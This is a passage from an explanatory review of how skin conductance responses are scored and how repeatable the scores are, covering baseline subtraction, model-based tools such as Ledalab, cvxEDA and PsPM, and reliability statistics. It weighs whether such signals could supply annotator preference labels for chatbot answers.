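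Benedek and Kaernbach simulated two identical responses of 1 microsiemens, only one of which belonged to an event. When the unrelated response began more than about three seconds before the event's response, trough-to-peak scoring underestimated the event's response by up to 43%. When it began between three seconds and half a second before, the two merged into a single rise that started too early to count, so the score was zero. When it began at about the same time or up to three seconds later, the merged rise counted as one response of nearly 2 microsiemens. The simulation used the same response shape as the model, so it does not test the model independently, but it does show that overlap can make a trough-to-peak score too high as well as too low.

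In AI feedback, the order of reading therefore affects the score. An annotator who reads answer B straight after answer A may still be reacting to the end of A when the baseline for B is recorded. The stronger that reaction, the lower the score for B. A developer can randomise the order so that, over many pairs, the effect lowers both chatbots' scores about equally, but the second answer in any pair will still tend to score too low. A pause of about ten seconds between answers would help, but it would not separate reactions to neighbouring sentences within an answer.

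### Strong and weak stimuli

The most direct evidence on how much the choices matter comes from fear conditioning. In these experiments, one neutral signal, such as a picture, repeatedly comes before something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, while another signal never does. People who learn the difference should respond more to the warning signal than to the safe one.

In *A data multiverse analysis investigating non-model based SCR quantification approaches*, Sjouwerman, Illius and colleagues (2022) rescored existing recordings from 118 people in an experiment with a warning signal and a safe signal, using different versions of baseline subtraction. They varied the length of the baseline and the start and end of the window for the peak, among other things. The average difference in response between the two signals was about the same size across 150 reasonable combinations, and a standard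 trough-to-peak analysis gave a similar result. In a further set of 605 combinations, the type of transformation had a strong effect.

Different versions of baseline subtraction agreed well on responses to the unpleasant event and the warning signal, but only moderately or poorly on the weaker responses to the safe signal. This is expected, because an error of 0.1 microsiemens is small relative to a response of 1 microsiemens but as large as a response of 0.1.

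Sjouwerman and colleagues also found that baseline subtraction often picked the wrong point as the peak, especially after the safe signal. Negative scores were also most common after the safe signal, followed by the warning signal and then the unpleasant event. The errors are therefore uneven across the conditions a researcher wants to compare. Dropping all negative scores, for example, removes the most trials from the safe signal and raises its average the most.

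These results are reassuring for someone who wants to know whether 118 people respond more, on average, to a danger signal than to a safe one. They are less reassuring for a developer who wants to know how one annotator reacted to one answer, because most chatbot answers are probably closer to the safe signal than to an electric shock, and the versions disagree on the safe signal. The study used only one set of recordings, so the exact amount of disagreement may differ elsewhere. *Navigating the manyverse of skin conductance response quantification approaches* (2022) also found substantial variation within most of the methods it compared, so the problem is not limited to baseline subtraction.

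### Differences between people

Render and colleagues write that baseline subtraction "eliminated" individual differences in physiological activity. That is true of differences in level, at least when the baseline is sound, but it is not true of differences in responsiveness. A simple model makes the distinction clear. Let L be a person's level, r the strength of the nerve signal that an event triggers, and k the number of microsiemens by which that person's skin conductance rises for each unit of signal. Then:

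conductance before the event = L

conductance at the peak = L + k × r

score = k × r

Baseline subtraction removes differences in level but not differences in k. Suppose two annotators read the same insulting answer, which triggers the same nerve signal in both. One annotator's conductance rises from 4.0 to 4.2 microsiemens and the other's from 12.0 to 12.8. Subtraction removes the gap of 8 microsiemens between their levels, but the second annotator still scores four times as high as the first. A fixed minimum of 0.05 microsiemens adds to the distortion, because many real responses from a person with a low k may fall below it and be scored as zero.

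Subtraction also doesn't always fully remove the effect of a person's baseline level. Render and colleagues removed 4.45% of trials because the readings went beyond the equipment's range. People with high baseline levels are closer to that limit, so they would probably lose more of their largest responses, and no later calculation can recover peaks that the device didn't record.

The usual remedy for differences in k is to standardise within each person. The researcher subtracts the person's mean score m and divides by the standard deviation s, a measure of how widely that person's scores vary:

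z = (score − m) / s

Bach and colleagues applied the same formula to each person's entire recording because response size can vary between people for reasons such as skin properties. Zhou and colleagues took logarithms of the scores, then standardised them. In either case, a person with a high k also has a larger standard deviation, so k cancels out.

Standardisation removes more than k, however. Take three annotators who each read three answers.

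| Annotator | Scores in microsiemens | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate responses | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Large responses | 0.40, 0.80, 1.20 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Almost no response | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 | −1, 0, 1 |

Standardising corrects an irrelevant difference if the annotator with large responses has more responsive skin than the one with moderate responses, but it removes the finding if that annotator was more disturbed by the answers' content. It also gives the third annotator's scores, which may be only noise, the same weight as everyone else's.

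Benedek and Kaernbach report that six participants (12.5%) showed no significant responses, even to noise bursts as loud as 95 decibels. A developer who standardised scores would first need to exclude such people, using a minimum response size in microsiemens, and would then have no skin conductance evidence of what they thought of the answers.

Standardised scores also depend on what else a person read. An answer that scores well above average in a dull session might score below average in one full of violent material. This doesn't matter much if every annotator sees the same answers, but annotators usually work through different batches. Comparing the same annotator's scores for two answers avoids the problem, because standardising doesn't change which one scored higher.

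### Responses that the event did not cause

Baseline subtraction can credit an event with a response it did not cause, even when the level is steady, responses do not overlap and the annotator's skin is responsive. Suppose the level is 5.00 microsiemens and conductance rises to 5.20 three seconds after an answer appears on the screen. The score is 0.20 whether the annotator was reacting to the answer or the response was spontaneous and would have happened without it, because the calculation uses only the average before the answer and the maximum after it.

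Trough-to-peak scoring has the same weakness, but it usually takes account of when the rise began, which excludes some responses that the event didn't cause. For example, a spontaneous response might start half a second before the answer appears and rise steadily to 0.20 over two seconds. A researcher who accepts only rises that begin one to four seconds after the event will reject it. Baseline subtraction with a one-second baseline and a peak window from one to five seconds gives it a score of about 0.19, because the peak falls inside the window and three-quarters of the rise comes after the baseline has ended.

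Visual inspection helps with some of these cases. Ney and colleagues designed their program to propose a trough and a peak for each event, which a person can then correct. They display breathing alongside so that the scorer can spot a disturbance. Their scorers disagreed mostly about which time window a response belonged to. A careful scorer can reject a rise that starts too early or follows a deep breath, but a spontaneous response that begins two seconds after the event looks just like one the event caused.

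Benedek and Kaernbach accept that experimental design can prevent responses to successive events from overlapping but can never rule out interference from spontaneous responses. A researcher can estimate how much spontaneous responses contribute on average by scoring stretches of the recording with no events. If those stretches average 0.03 microsiemens and the stretches after an answer average 0.08, the answers probably account for the difference. This comparison needs many trials, and it can't identify which individual scores came from spontaneous responses.

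## Do model-based methods separate the signal better?

Baseline subtraction and trough-to-peak scoring each reduce a response to the difference between two conductance levels. Model-based methods use much more of the recording. They start with a mathematical description of how a burst of nerve activity raises conductance, then estimate the nerve activity that best explains the recorded curve.

The description is much the same in all of them. Conductance at time t is the sum of a slow level, the effects of the nerve bursts, and noise:

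conductance(t) = level(t) + Σ aᵢ × h(t − tᵢ) + noise(t)

The function h is the shape of a standard response, and burst i happens at time tᵢ with strength aᵢ. The middle term is the convolution of the bursts with h, which is the sum of copies of h, each placed at the time of a burst and scaled by that burst's strength.

A common choice for the shape is the Bateman function, which pharmacologists use to describe a drug entering and leaving the body:

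h(t) = exp(−t/τ₂) − exp(−t/τ₁)

*Decomposition of skin conductance data by means of nonnegative deconvolution* (Benedek and Kaernbach, 2010) derives the shape of a skin conductance response from the movement of sweat, which diffuses from the duct into the dry outer skin, then gradually leaves it. The time constant τ₁ mainly controls the rise, and τ₂ the recovery. When τ₁ is 0.75 seconds and τ₂ is 2 seconds, the response peaks 1.2 seconds after it begins. Raising τ₂ to 20 seconds moves the peak to 2.6 seconds and makes the response fade far more slowly.

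### Taking overlapping responses apart

Suppose that, one to five seconds after a burst, the standard shape stands at 0.5, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its full height. A burst of strength 0.40 occurs at zero seconds and another of 0.20 at two seconds. With the level already removed, conductance in microsiemens is:

| Seconds | First response | Second response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
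| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The sum never rises again after two seconds, so trough-to-peak scoring detects only one of the two responses. Anyone who knows the standard shape can recover both. The reading of 0.20 at one second implies a burst of 0.20 / 0.5, or 0.40, at zero seconds. After subtracting the whole response to that burst, the first remaining value is 0.10 at three seconds, which implies a burst of 0.20 at two seconds. Subtracting the second response leaves nothing. This procedure is called deconvolution because it reverses the convolution.

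Noise makes recovering the bursts much harder. If an error raised the first reading from 0.20 to 0.22, the same arithmetic would give 0.44 for the first burst, −0.08 at one second, when there was no burst, and 0.31 instead of 0.20 for the burst at two seconds. The negative value is physically impossible because a nerve's firing rate can't fall below zero. The programs below differ largely in how they keep small errors from turning into false bursts.

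### Ledalab

Benedek and Kaernbach's methods are available in a program called Ledalab. Their nonnegative deconvolution also deals with variation in the shape of real responses. It draws on Robert Edelberg's theory that sweat first seeps from the duct into the surrounding skin, producing a rather flat response. If the pressure in the duct grows high enough, the pore opens, sweat escapes, and conductance briefly shoots up and falls back.

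For a peaked response with readings of 0.20, 0.40, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.02, ordinary deconvolution assigns a burst of 0.40, which predicts 0.24 at three seconds. The actual reading is 0.08 lower, so the calculation produces a negative burst. Nonnegative deconvolution fits the largest copy of the standard shape that stays under the curve at every point, which here has a strength of 0.20. This leaves a remainder of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.04 in the first three seconds. Benedek and Kaernbach attribute such remainders to the opening of the pores. That explanation is plausible, but the remainder could also include other departures from the standard shape.

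Ledalab also offers a continuous version, which allows negative values. Both versions estimate the slow background level from what remains after they deconvolve the recording once and remove the bursts they detect. They also adjust the response shape to each recording.

Ledalab estimates nerve activity without using the times of the events. The researcher then chooses a window, such as one to four seconds after the event, and scores the estimated activity inside it. Ledalab can separate a spontaneous response from one that overlaps it, but it will count both if they fall inside the window.

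### cvxEDA

Greco, Valenza and colleagues published cvxEDA in 2015. The program fits the level and the bursts at the same time, and looks for the combination with the lowest total cost:

cost = misfit + α × total strength of the bursts + γ × size of the swings in the level

The misfit is the squared difference between the recording and the model's curve. Bursts can't be negative. The second term adds a penalty for nerve activity, weighted by α, so a burst stays in the solution only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Without this term, the program could fit every wobble in the recording with a tiny burst. The third term similarly penalizes the level, which the program models as a smooth curve.

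The "cvx" in cvxEDA stands for convex, which means the function it minimizes is shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms, so the program reaches the same lowest value wherever it starts. But the result isn't necessarily correct, because it depends on the researcher's settings. For example, a high α removes false bursts but also shrinks or deletes weak real ones.

Bach and Melinscak (2020), in *Psychophysiological modelling and the measurement of fear conditioning*, class cvxEDA with Ledalab as a hybrid. cvxEDA estimates nerve activity, but the researcher still needs a separate rule to turn that estimate into a score for an event.

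### SCRalyze and PsPM

Bach and colleagues took a different route, borrowed from brain imaging. Their program, SCRalyze, needs to know when each event happened before it starts. For each type of event, it builds the curve that would appear if every such event caused one burst of standard strength at a fixed delay. It then looks for the weights that bring the sum of these curves closest to the recording. With two types of event, A and B, the equation is:

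filtered conductance(t) = βA × xA(t) + βB × xB(t) + error(t)

Here xA and xB are the expected curves, and βA and βB are the estimated sizes of the responses. This is an ordinary regression, or general linear model. If A happened at zero seconds and B at two seconds in the table above, βA would be 0.40 and βB would be 0.20.

The program doesn't model everything in the recording. A spontaneous response that doesn't closely follow an event fits neither curve, so most of it goes into the error term. One that starts just after an event raises that event's weight, but the effect averages out over many events. A filter removes slow changes in skin conductance level before the regression.

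To find the standard shape, Bach and colleagues collected 440 responses to loud noises and disturbing pictures from 22 people. A single shape for everyone explained 53% of the variation, a separate shape for each person explained 68%, and a separate shape for each person and type of stimulus explained 73%. The remaining variation included spontaneous responses and noise. Because responses differ in shape between people, a fixed shape will fit some people badly. The program partly corrects for this with a second curve that moves the peak a little earlier or later.

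SCRalyze has since become PsPM (psychophysiological modelling), which also handles pupil size, heartbeat and breathing. PsPM has a second, more flexible skin conductance model for fear conditioning, in which the delay and duration of the nerve activity can vary.

| | Ledalab | cvxEDA | General linear model in SCRalyze and PsPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | What remains after removing the bursts | A smooth curve, fitted together with the bursts | A filter removes it beforehand |
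| Response shape | Bateman function, adjusted to each recording | Bateman function with preset time constants | One standard shape, with small shifts in timing |
| Timing of bursts | Any time | Any time | A fixed delay after each known event |

The standard regression gives one weight for all events of a type, which suits a psychologist comparing conditions. A developer who wants a score for each answer would need a separate curve for each event. *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, a recent experiment, used a separate curve for each signal, shock and startling sound. Each weight then depends on a single response, so noise is no longer averaged out across events. If two events come very close together, their expected curves nearly coincide, and a little noise can shift much of the estimated response from one event to the other.

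### How well do the models recover a known difference?

Nobody can look up the true arousal of a person at a given moment, so researchers test scoring methods on differences that they have created themselves. They might show people gruesome pictures and dull ones, assume that the gruesome ones are more arousing, and see which method separates the two most clearly. Mancinelli and Bach (2026), in *Experiment-based calibration*, define retrodictive validity as the correlation between the measured values and those the experimenter set out to produce. When there are only two conditions, researchers can also express it as an effect size:

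d = average difference between the conditions / standard deviation of that difference

If people score 0.05 microsiemens higher on average for the gruesome pictures, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across people, then d is 0.5. Because d depends on how gruesome the pictures were as well as on how good the method is, it is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same recordings.

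*A head-to-head comparison of SCRalyze and Ledalab* (Bach, 2014) reports such a test on four experiments, each with 38 to 61 usable participants. Participants saw emotional pictures, neutral pictures or faces. The last comparison below tested whether each method could distinguish a neutral picture from an empty moment between pictures. The table gives t-values, which are higher when a method separates the conditions more clearly. Ledalab produces several scores, and the table lists the best-performing one.

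| Comparison | SCRalyze | Ledalab, best score | Peak scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant v. neutral pictures, first experiment | 7.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Unpleasant v. neutral pictures, second experiment | 6.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Pleasant v. neutral pictures | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Fearful v. angry faces | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Neutral picture v. no picture | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

SCRalyze beat peak scoring in all five comparisons and beat Ledalab in four. For pleasant pictures, its lead over Ledalab's best score was not decisive. The other gaps matter in practice. In the first row, a researcher using peak scoring would need roughly three times as many participants as one using SCRalyze to get the same t-value.

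A method could also look sensitive by reporting differences that don't exist. To rule this out, Bach split the responses to unpleasant pictures into two random groups 1,000 times and counted how often each method reported a difference between them. Chance alone should produce about 50 false positives. SCRalyze produced 53, peak scoring 57, and Ledalab's scores between 47 and 60.

Ledalab has a detailed model of the sweat glands, yet in most comparisons it did no better than peak scoring. Bach attributes this to Ledalab fitting nearly every feature of the recording, including the noise, so that some of the noise ends up in its estimate of nerve activity. SCRalyze explains much less of the recording but concentrates on the part that the events could have caused. If that is right, SCRalyze's advantage comes mostly from using the timing of the events.

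Bach is the main developer of SCRalyze and says so in the paper. Two of the four data sets had already been used in earlier work on improving the program, so they weren't an entirely fresh test of its recommended settings. Unlike Ledalab, SCRalyze also standardises each person's data automatically, which contributed to its lead. When Bach standardised Ledalab's scores too, Ledalab's best t-value in the first comparison rose from 4.4 to 6.7, though SCRalyze still did better in four of the five comparisons. Bach lists no standardised version of peak scoring, so some of SCRalyze's lead over that method may come from standardisation rather than the model.

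Model-based methods also did better in fear conditioning, at least in results from Bach's group. Across two experiments, Bach and Melinscak report average effect sizes of 0.44 for peak scoring, 0.53 for Ledalab and 0.75 for PsPM's flexible model. From these, they calculate that a trial of a drug that halves a fear memory would need at least 514 people with peak scoring, 342 with Ledalab and 174 with PsPM.

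They also describe a test by Green, Kragel and colleagues, which had more mixed results. The general linear model best distinguished the phases of one experiment, but in a second, scoring peaks by hand beat every other method. Bach and Melinscak fairly object that it is less clear how much arousal should have differed between those phases. The hand-scored result fits a view that Ney and colleagues attribute to most researchers, that manually inspected scores are better than those from most automated methods.

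Kuhn, Gerlicher and Lonsdorf compared a wider range of methods in *Navigating the manyverse of skin conductance response quantification approaches*. They scored two fear-conditioning data sets in seven ways: trough-to-peak (done by each of two people), a baseline-subtraction script, Ledalab, and four PsPM models. No method consistently gave the largest effects, though some agreed with one another within each data set. This is evidence against any claim that a model-based method does best regardless of the experiment, but weaker evidence against the claim that one does best on average, because two data sets are too few to estimate an average well.

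A preprint, *Optimal quantification of fear conditioning from skin conductance data*, compares many versions of the PsPM model on a much larger sample of 17 public data sets and 543 people. It analyses experiments with a short gap between signal and shock (up to four seconds) separately from those with a long one (more than six). For both kinds of experiment, several optimised versions substantially outperformed every traditional form of peak scoring. They also outperformed PsPM's default settings, so a developer who installed the program without changing those settings wouldn't get the full benefit. Resampling the data showed that researchers need at least 100 to 200 participants to rank the methods reliably. Each of Bach's four experiments was therefore too small to establish the ranking on its own, although large gaps like the one in the first row are harder to attribute to chance.

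On this evidence, a well-tuned model with known event times is probably better than peak scoring in fear conditioning. How much better is less certain, and much of the evidence still comes from the group that wrote the software. Skin conductance itself also limits what even a good model can recover. In nine fear-conditioning data sets analysed with PsPM, Mancinelli and Bach report effect sizes for skin conductance between 0.40 and 0.81. The time between heartbeats did better overall, enough to cut the size of a hypothetical drug trial from 96 people per group to 52. Researchers might therefore gain as much by measuring a different signal as by improving the model.

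### From electric shocks to paragraphs

Fear-conditioning experiments are unusually easy to model because the computer records exactly when each cue appears, the cues are simple, and the same few events repeat many times. With a written answer, the developer may know only when it appeared on the screen. The regression will then fit a burst just after that moment, and a reaction to the fifth sentence will mostly count as error.

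Eye tracking could give better estimates of when an annotator reads each sentence, or the page could reveal the sentences one at a time. Either method would give the regression event times to use, but with a new sentence every few seconds, the response curves would overlap heavily. People also don't necessarily react at a fixed delay after a sentence begins. A joke may work only at its last word, and an annotator may notice a factual error two sentences late.

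A different problem is that the filter removes slow changes in skin conductance. With the setting Bach used, a lasting rise of 1 microsiemens shrinks to about 0.37 within three seconds and to 0.04 within ten. This is useful when drift is a nuisance and responses are brief, but an annotator who grows steadily more irritated over a 30-second answer would produce such a slow change.

Ledalab and cvxEDA avoid some of these difficulties because they don't need event times. A developer could use them to estimate the average nerve activity per second during each answer, which wouldn't rise just because the answer was longer, as a count of skin conductance responses would. But the estimate would still include activity caused by sighs and stray thoughts, and it wouldn't use the timing information that seems to have made SCRalyze more sensitive.

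Bach and Melinscak caution that settings tuned on one experiment are strictly the best only for the same or very similar procedures. Changing the colour of the signals should be harmless, but changing the timing or complicating each trial might not be. They advise against using PsPM's flexible model when the gap between signal and shock is much longer than the four seconds they tested.

Skin conductance can fail to show learning when a reward replaces the shock. In a 2025 study described in the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience's *News from the Critical Intelligence Lab*, 71 people in two experiments learned that one of two coloured triangles predicted a sip of fruit juice. Skin conductance didn't distinguish between the triangles, but a model of the time between heartbeats did in both experiments. A model that separates overlapping responses also can't help when there is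 no response, which was a common problem in another study of reward learning. *Intra-individual comparison of appetitive trace and delay conditioning in humans* used Ledalab, and in at least one session, 40 participants showed no measurable response on more than half the trials. Those who did respond were no more likely to do so to the signal for a reward.

A developer could test the methods on reading, for example by planting insults at known points in otherwise ordinary answers and checking which method detects them. However, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience summarises a theoretical paper by Bach showing that, when methods pick up different mental states, this kind of test favours the method whose state is closest to what the experimenter changed. The method that detects the most planted insults may be good at detecting offence or surprise, but no better than the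 others at telling which of two polite answers an annotator prefers.

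## How repeatable are the measurements?

A score is of little use if measuring the same thing again gives a very different one. With skin conductance, "the same thing" can mean a person, a group, or a person's reaction to one particular text, and the evidence differs for each. If annotators read a set of answers today and again next month, a developer might want to know about:

- Rank stability: whether the annotators with the largest responses today also have the largest next month.
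- Group repeatability: whether the average across all annotators shows the same pattern both times.
- Item repeatability: whether a given annotator again responds more to the same answers.

In fear-conditioning research, most published figures are for rank stability, because psychologists want to tell people apart, for instance to predict which patients will benefit from anxiety treatment. A developer who wants to know which of two answers an annotator prefers depends instead on item repeatability.

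### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of rank stability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

If the variance between people is 0.04 and the error variance is 0.01, the ICC is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. If the variance between people is only 0.01 and the error variance is the same, the ICC falls to 0.5. A low ICC can therefore mean that the measurement is noisy or just that the people hardly differ.

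Researchers estimate the ICC from repeated measurements. Dabbagh, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn*, use this version:

ICC = (B − E) / (B + (k − 1) × E)

Here k is the number of measurements per person, B is k times the variance of people's average scores, and E is the error variance. If the first group above were measured twice, B would be 0.09 and E would be 0.01, which again gives 0.8.

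This version ignores a shift that affects everyone equally. If three people score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 microsiemens on one day and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the next, it gives a perfect 1. A stricter version, which measures absolute agreement, gives 0.89 because everyone's score went up.

Researchers label these numbers differently. Dabbagh and colleagues call an ICC below 0.4 poor, 0.4 to 0.59 fair, 0.6 to 0.74 good, and anything higher excellent. Klingelhöfer-Jens, Ehlers and colleagues (2022), in *Robust group- but limited individual-level (longitudinal) reliability*, call anything below 0.5 poor. They warn that these cut-offs are arbitrary and come from work on questionnaires, which are less noisy than laboratory experiments.

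### Six months apart

Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues reanalysed a fear-conditioning experiment with 120 participants, 71 of whom had usable data from two occasions six months apart. On the first day of each occasion, they saw two abstract pictures 14 times each. One always came with an electric shock to the hand, and the other never did. On the second day, the pictures appeared without shocks, so that the learned fear could fade.

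Rank stability over the six months was limited. The ICCs for skin conductance ranged from 0.03 to 0.61, depending on the picture and the stage of the experiment.

The measurements agreed much better within a single session. The researchers averaged each person's responses to the odd-numbered and the even-numbered presentations, then correlated the two averages across people. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.94 for the shocks and 0.54 to 0.85 for the pictures, so noisy recordings alone are unlikely to explain the low six-month figures. Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues suspect that people's responses really did change, since season, hormones and life events can all affect them. Such changes are a problem for predicting a patient's relapse, but they matter less to a developer who wants a person's immediate reaction to an answer.

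To measure how repeatable the group's responses were, the researchers averaged everyone's response to each successive presentation, then calculated how much of the variation in the second occasion's averages could be explained by the first occasion's.

| Response to | While learning | While the fear faded |
|---|---|---|
| The safe picture | 76% | 67% |
| The warning picture | 64% | 22% |
| The difference between the pictures | 41% | 20% |
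| The shock | 20% | No shocks |

Averages over dozens of people repeat better than individual scores, partly because averaging cancels much of the error. Each figure is rough because it is based on only 13 or 14 presentations.

The shock has the lowest figure in the learning stage even though responses to it had the highest correlations within a session. People who responded strongly to one shock responded strongly to the next, which keeps their ranks steady. But the group's average may have stayed about the same from shock to shock, which would leave little pattern to repeat on a second occasion. This explanation is a guess, but the figures show that good results on one kind of repeatability don't guarantee good results on another.

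### Pain and listening

Skin conductance was much more repeatable in the pain study by Dabbagh and colleagues. They heated a patch of each volunteer's forearm to 48°C for one second, 20 times a day on two consecutive days, and averaged each person's responses for each day. For the 38 people with usable recordings, the ICC was 0.77, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.88.

Skin conductance was less repeatable in *Measures of Listening Effort Are Multidimensional* (Alhanbali, Dawes and colleagues, 2019), a study of how hard people work to understand speech. Participants aged 55 to 85, many with hearing loss, had to remember digits spoken over noise, and thirty of them repeated the test a week later. The reliability of skin conductance was only fair, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. They suggest that it may be more sensitive to emotion than their other measures. They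 had also found that it took about three minutes to settle.

These two studies differ in too many ways to show that strong stimuli give more repeatable results. The listening study used a longer interval and older participants. It also compared average conductance during the task with a seven-minute baseline, so it measured the slow level rather than brief responses. The fear-conditioning experiment allows a fairer comparison because the same people received the shocks and saw the pictures in the same session. Their responses to the shocks were more consistent.

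A stronger stimulus makes the measurements more repeatable because it increases the responses more than the error. Suppose responses to a mild stimulus have a variance of 0.01 between people, and the error variance is also 0.01. The ICC is then 0.5. A stimulus that triples everyone's response multiplies the variance between people by nine. If the error stays the same, the ICC rises to 0.09 / 0.10, or 0.9. In practice the error probably grows too, but not enough to cancel the gain.

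In this example, people differ only in how responsive their skin is. Even with an ICC of 0.9, which is excellent on any scale, we could not tell who found the stimulus more unpleasant.

Both studies also collected self-reports. Pain ratings had an ICC of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for skin conductance, a difference that could easily be chance. In the listening study, a questionnaire about the demands of the task had excellent reliability, well above that of skin conductance. A score for the change in fatigue had low reliability, mainly because people's ratings before the task varied so much from week to week. So there is little sign here that skin conductance is more repeatable than self-reports, though researchers turn to bodily signals hoping that it will be. However, pain and effort may be easier to report consistently than opinions about chatbot answers, which neither study tested.

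### One annotator, two answers

Rank stability can be high even when there is no item repeatability. In this invented example, three annotators read answers A and B in two sessions.

| Annotator | First session: A, B | Second session: A, B | Average in both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low responder | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Medium responder | 0.42, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.40 |
| High responder | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.82 | 0.80 |

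The annotators' averages are identical in the two sessions, so the ICC is 1. But every annotator responds more to A in the first session and more to B in the second. A developer who took the larger response as a sign of preference would reverse all three labels from one session to the next.

Comparing one annotator's reactions to two answers depends on item repeatability, and rank stability is little evidence of that. A developer could measure item repeatability using the same formula, with answers in place of people. The numerator would be the variance between answers in one annotator's stable reactions, and the error would be the variation in that annotator's reactions when rereading the same answer. None of the three studies calculated this.

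Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues tested whether people have a recognisable pattern of responses. They correlated each person's sequence of responses on the first occasion with the same person's sequence six months later, and then with everyone else's. While people were learning, their responses to the warning picture, their responses to the safe picture and the difference between the two were not significantly closer to their own later results than to other people's. People's responses were significantly closer to their own in only two of the seven comparisons, one for the shocks and one for the safe picture on the second day.

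This is weak evidence against item repeatability. Each sequence had only about 13 responses, six months is a long gap, and the participants were learning during the experiment, so successive presentations of a picture were not really the same item. A similar test on brain scans from the learning stage did identify individuals, so people's reactions had something personal and lasting that mostly did not show up in skin conductance.

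The differences between the two pictures are also informative. Within a session, their odd-even correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.60, well below those for either picture alone. This often happens with differences. Take two scores that each have a lasting variance of 0.04 and an error variance of 0.01, and therefore a reliability of 0.8. If most of the lasting variance is common to both (a covariance of 0.035), subtracting one score from the other removes nearly all of it:

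lasting variance of the difference = 0.04 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.035 = 0.01

error variance of the difference = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

The reliability of the difference is 0.01 / 0.03, or 0.33. Subtracting one score from the other removes what they share, including how responsive the person's skin is, which a developer wants removed. But the errors in both scores remain, and the difference between two answers may be small compared with them.

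In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged the same pairs twice favoured the same side 68% of the time. For skin conductance to match the repeatability of the labels it is supposed to improve on, the difference between an annotator's responses to the two sides would have to keep the same sign equally often. If these differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, that requires a correlation of about 0.54 between sessions. At a correlation of 0.33, they would keep the same sign 61% of the time.

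### Low reliability hides real relationships

Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues point out that unreliable measures limit how strongly two things can appear to be related. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between the strength of annotators' preferences and their skin conductance responses is 0.5. If the reliability is 0.4 for skin conductance and 0.6 for the preference ratings, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.24. The responses would appear to explain 6% of the variation in preferences instead of 25%. A study would need about 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the weaker correlation at the usual significance threshold, compared with about 30 for the stronger one.

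Because the scores are noisy, a small study that finds no link between skin conductance and preference doesn't rule one out. But a developer has only these noisy scores to work with, so they can't use the true correlation of 0.5 to infer an individual's preference.

### Averaging and habituation

The obvious remedy is to take more measurements. If one trial has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of n trials:

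reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A single trial with a reliability of 0.2 is nearly useless, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 16 such trials has a reliability of (16 × 0.2) / (1 + 15 × 0.2), or 0.8. The formula assumes that the trials are interchangeable and that their errors are independent.

Experiments have not matched this prediction. Dabbagh and colleagues combined four times as many heat stimuli per day, but skin conductance did not become more reliable. In the fear-conditioning experiment, adding trials made little difference to most of the ICCs. On the second day, the researchers gave a few reminder shocks, which briefly revive the fear. The ICCs after these shocks fell slightly as the researchers added later trials, which they attributed to the revival wearing off.

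One reason is that a person's state on a given day affects every trial in the session. Let the variance be 1 for lasting differences between people, 1 for day-to-day changes and 3 for error on a single trial. One trial still has a reliability of 1 / 5, or 0.2, from one day to another. Averaging 16 trials shrinks only the last part:

reliability between days = 1 / (1 + 1 + 3/16) ≈ 0.46

Agreement between days could not exceed 0.5, however many trials each session included. Two sets of 16 trials from the same day would still agree at 0.91, because the conditions particular to that day affect both sets. The fear-conditioning results also agree well within a session but poorly months later.

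Habituation, the weakening of responses to a repeated stimulus, also makes the measurements less repeatable. For example, an annotator's response to an answer might be 0.40 microsiemens on first reading and shrink by a fifth with each rereading, while each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.20 microsiemens.

| Readings | Average response | Error in the average | Response divided by error |
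|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2.4 |

Averaging repeated readings helps at first, but after about six, each new reading takes away more signal than it adds. People may habituate faster in practice, since someone who rereads a joke or an insult already knows what is coming.

Researchers can slow habituation by varying the stimulus. Dabbagh and colleagues moved the heat probe to a different one of five patches of skin between runs. A developer could similarly replace 16 readings of one answer with 16 different answers from the same chatbot. That would measure the reaction to the chatbot, which may be enough to choose between two models, but it wouldn't label any single answer. Annotators would probably also habituate to the task as a whole, so answers late in a session would score lower regardless of quality.

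People may differ in how quickly they habituate. *Sensory Habituation as a Shared Mechanism for Sensory Over-Responsivity and Obsessive–Compulsive Symptoms* scores habituation separately from average response size because it treats habituation as a possible source of symptoms. An average over many trials mixes the two, so someone who responds strongly once and then stops can have the same average as someone who responds weakly every time.

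### People who barely respond

Some people produce too few responses to average. Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues excluded anyone who showed no response to more than nine of the 14 shocks on the first day, or to any of the three reminder shocks on the second. This rule removed eight of the 120 participants at the first measurement and 11 more six months later, all of whom had responded well enough the first time. Non-response can therefore change over time, so a developer could not rely on screening people for it once.

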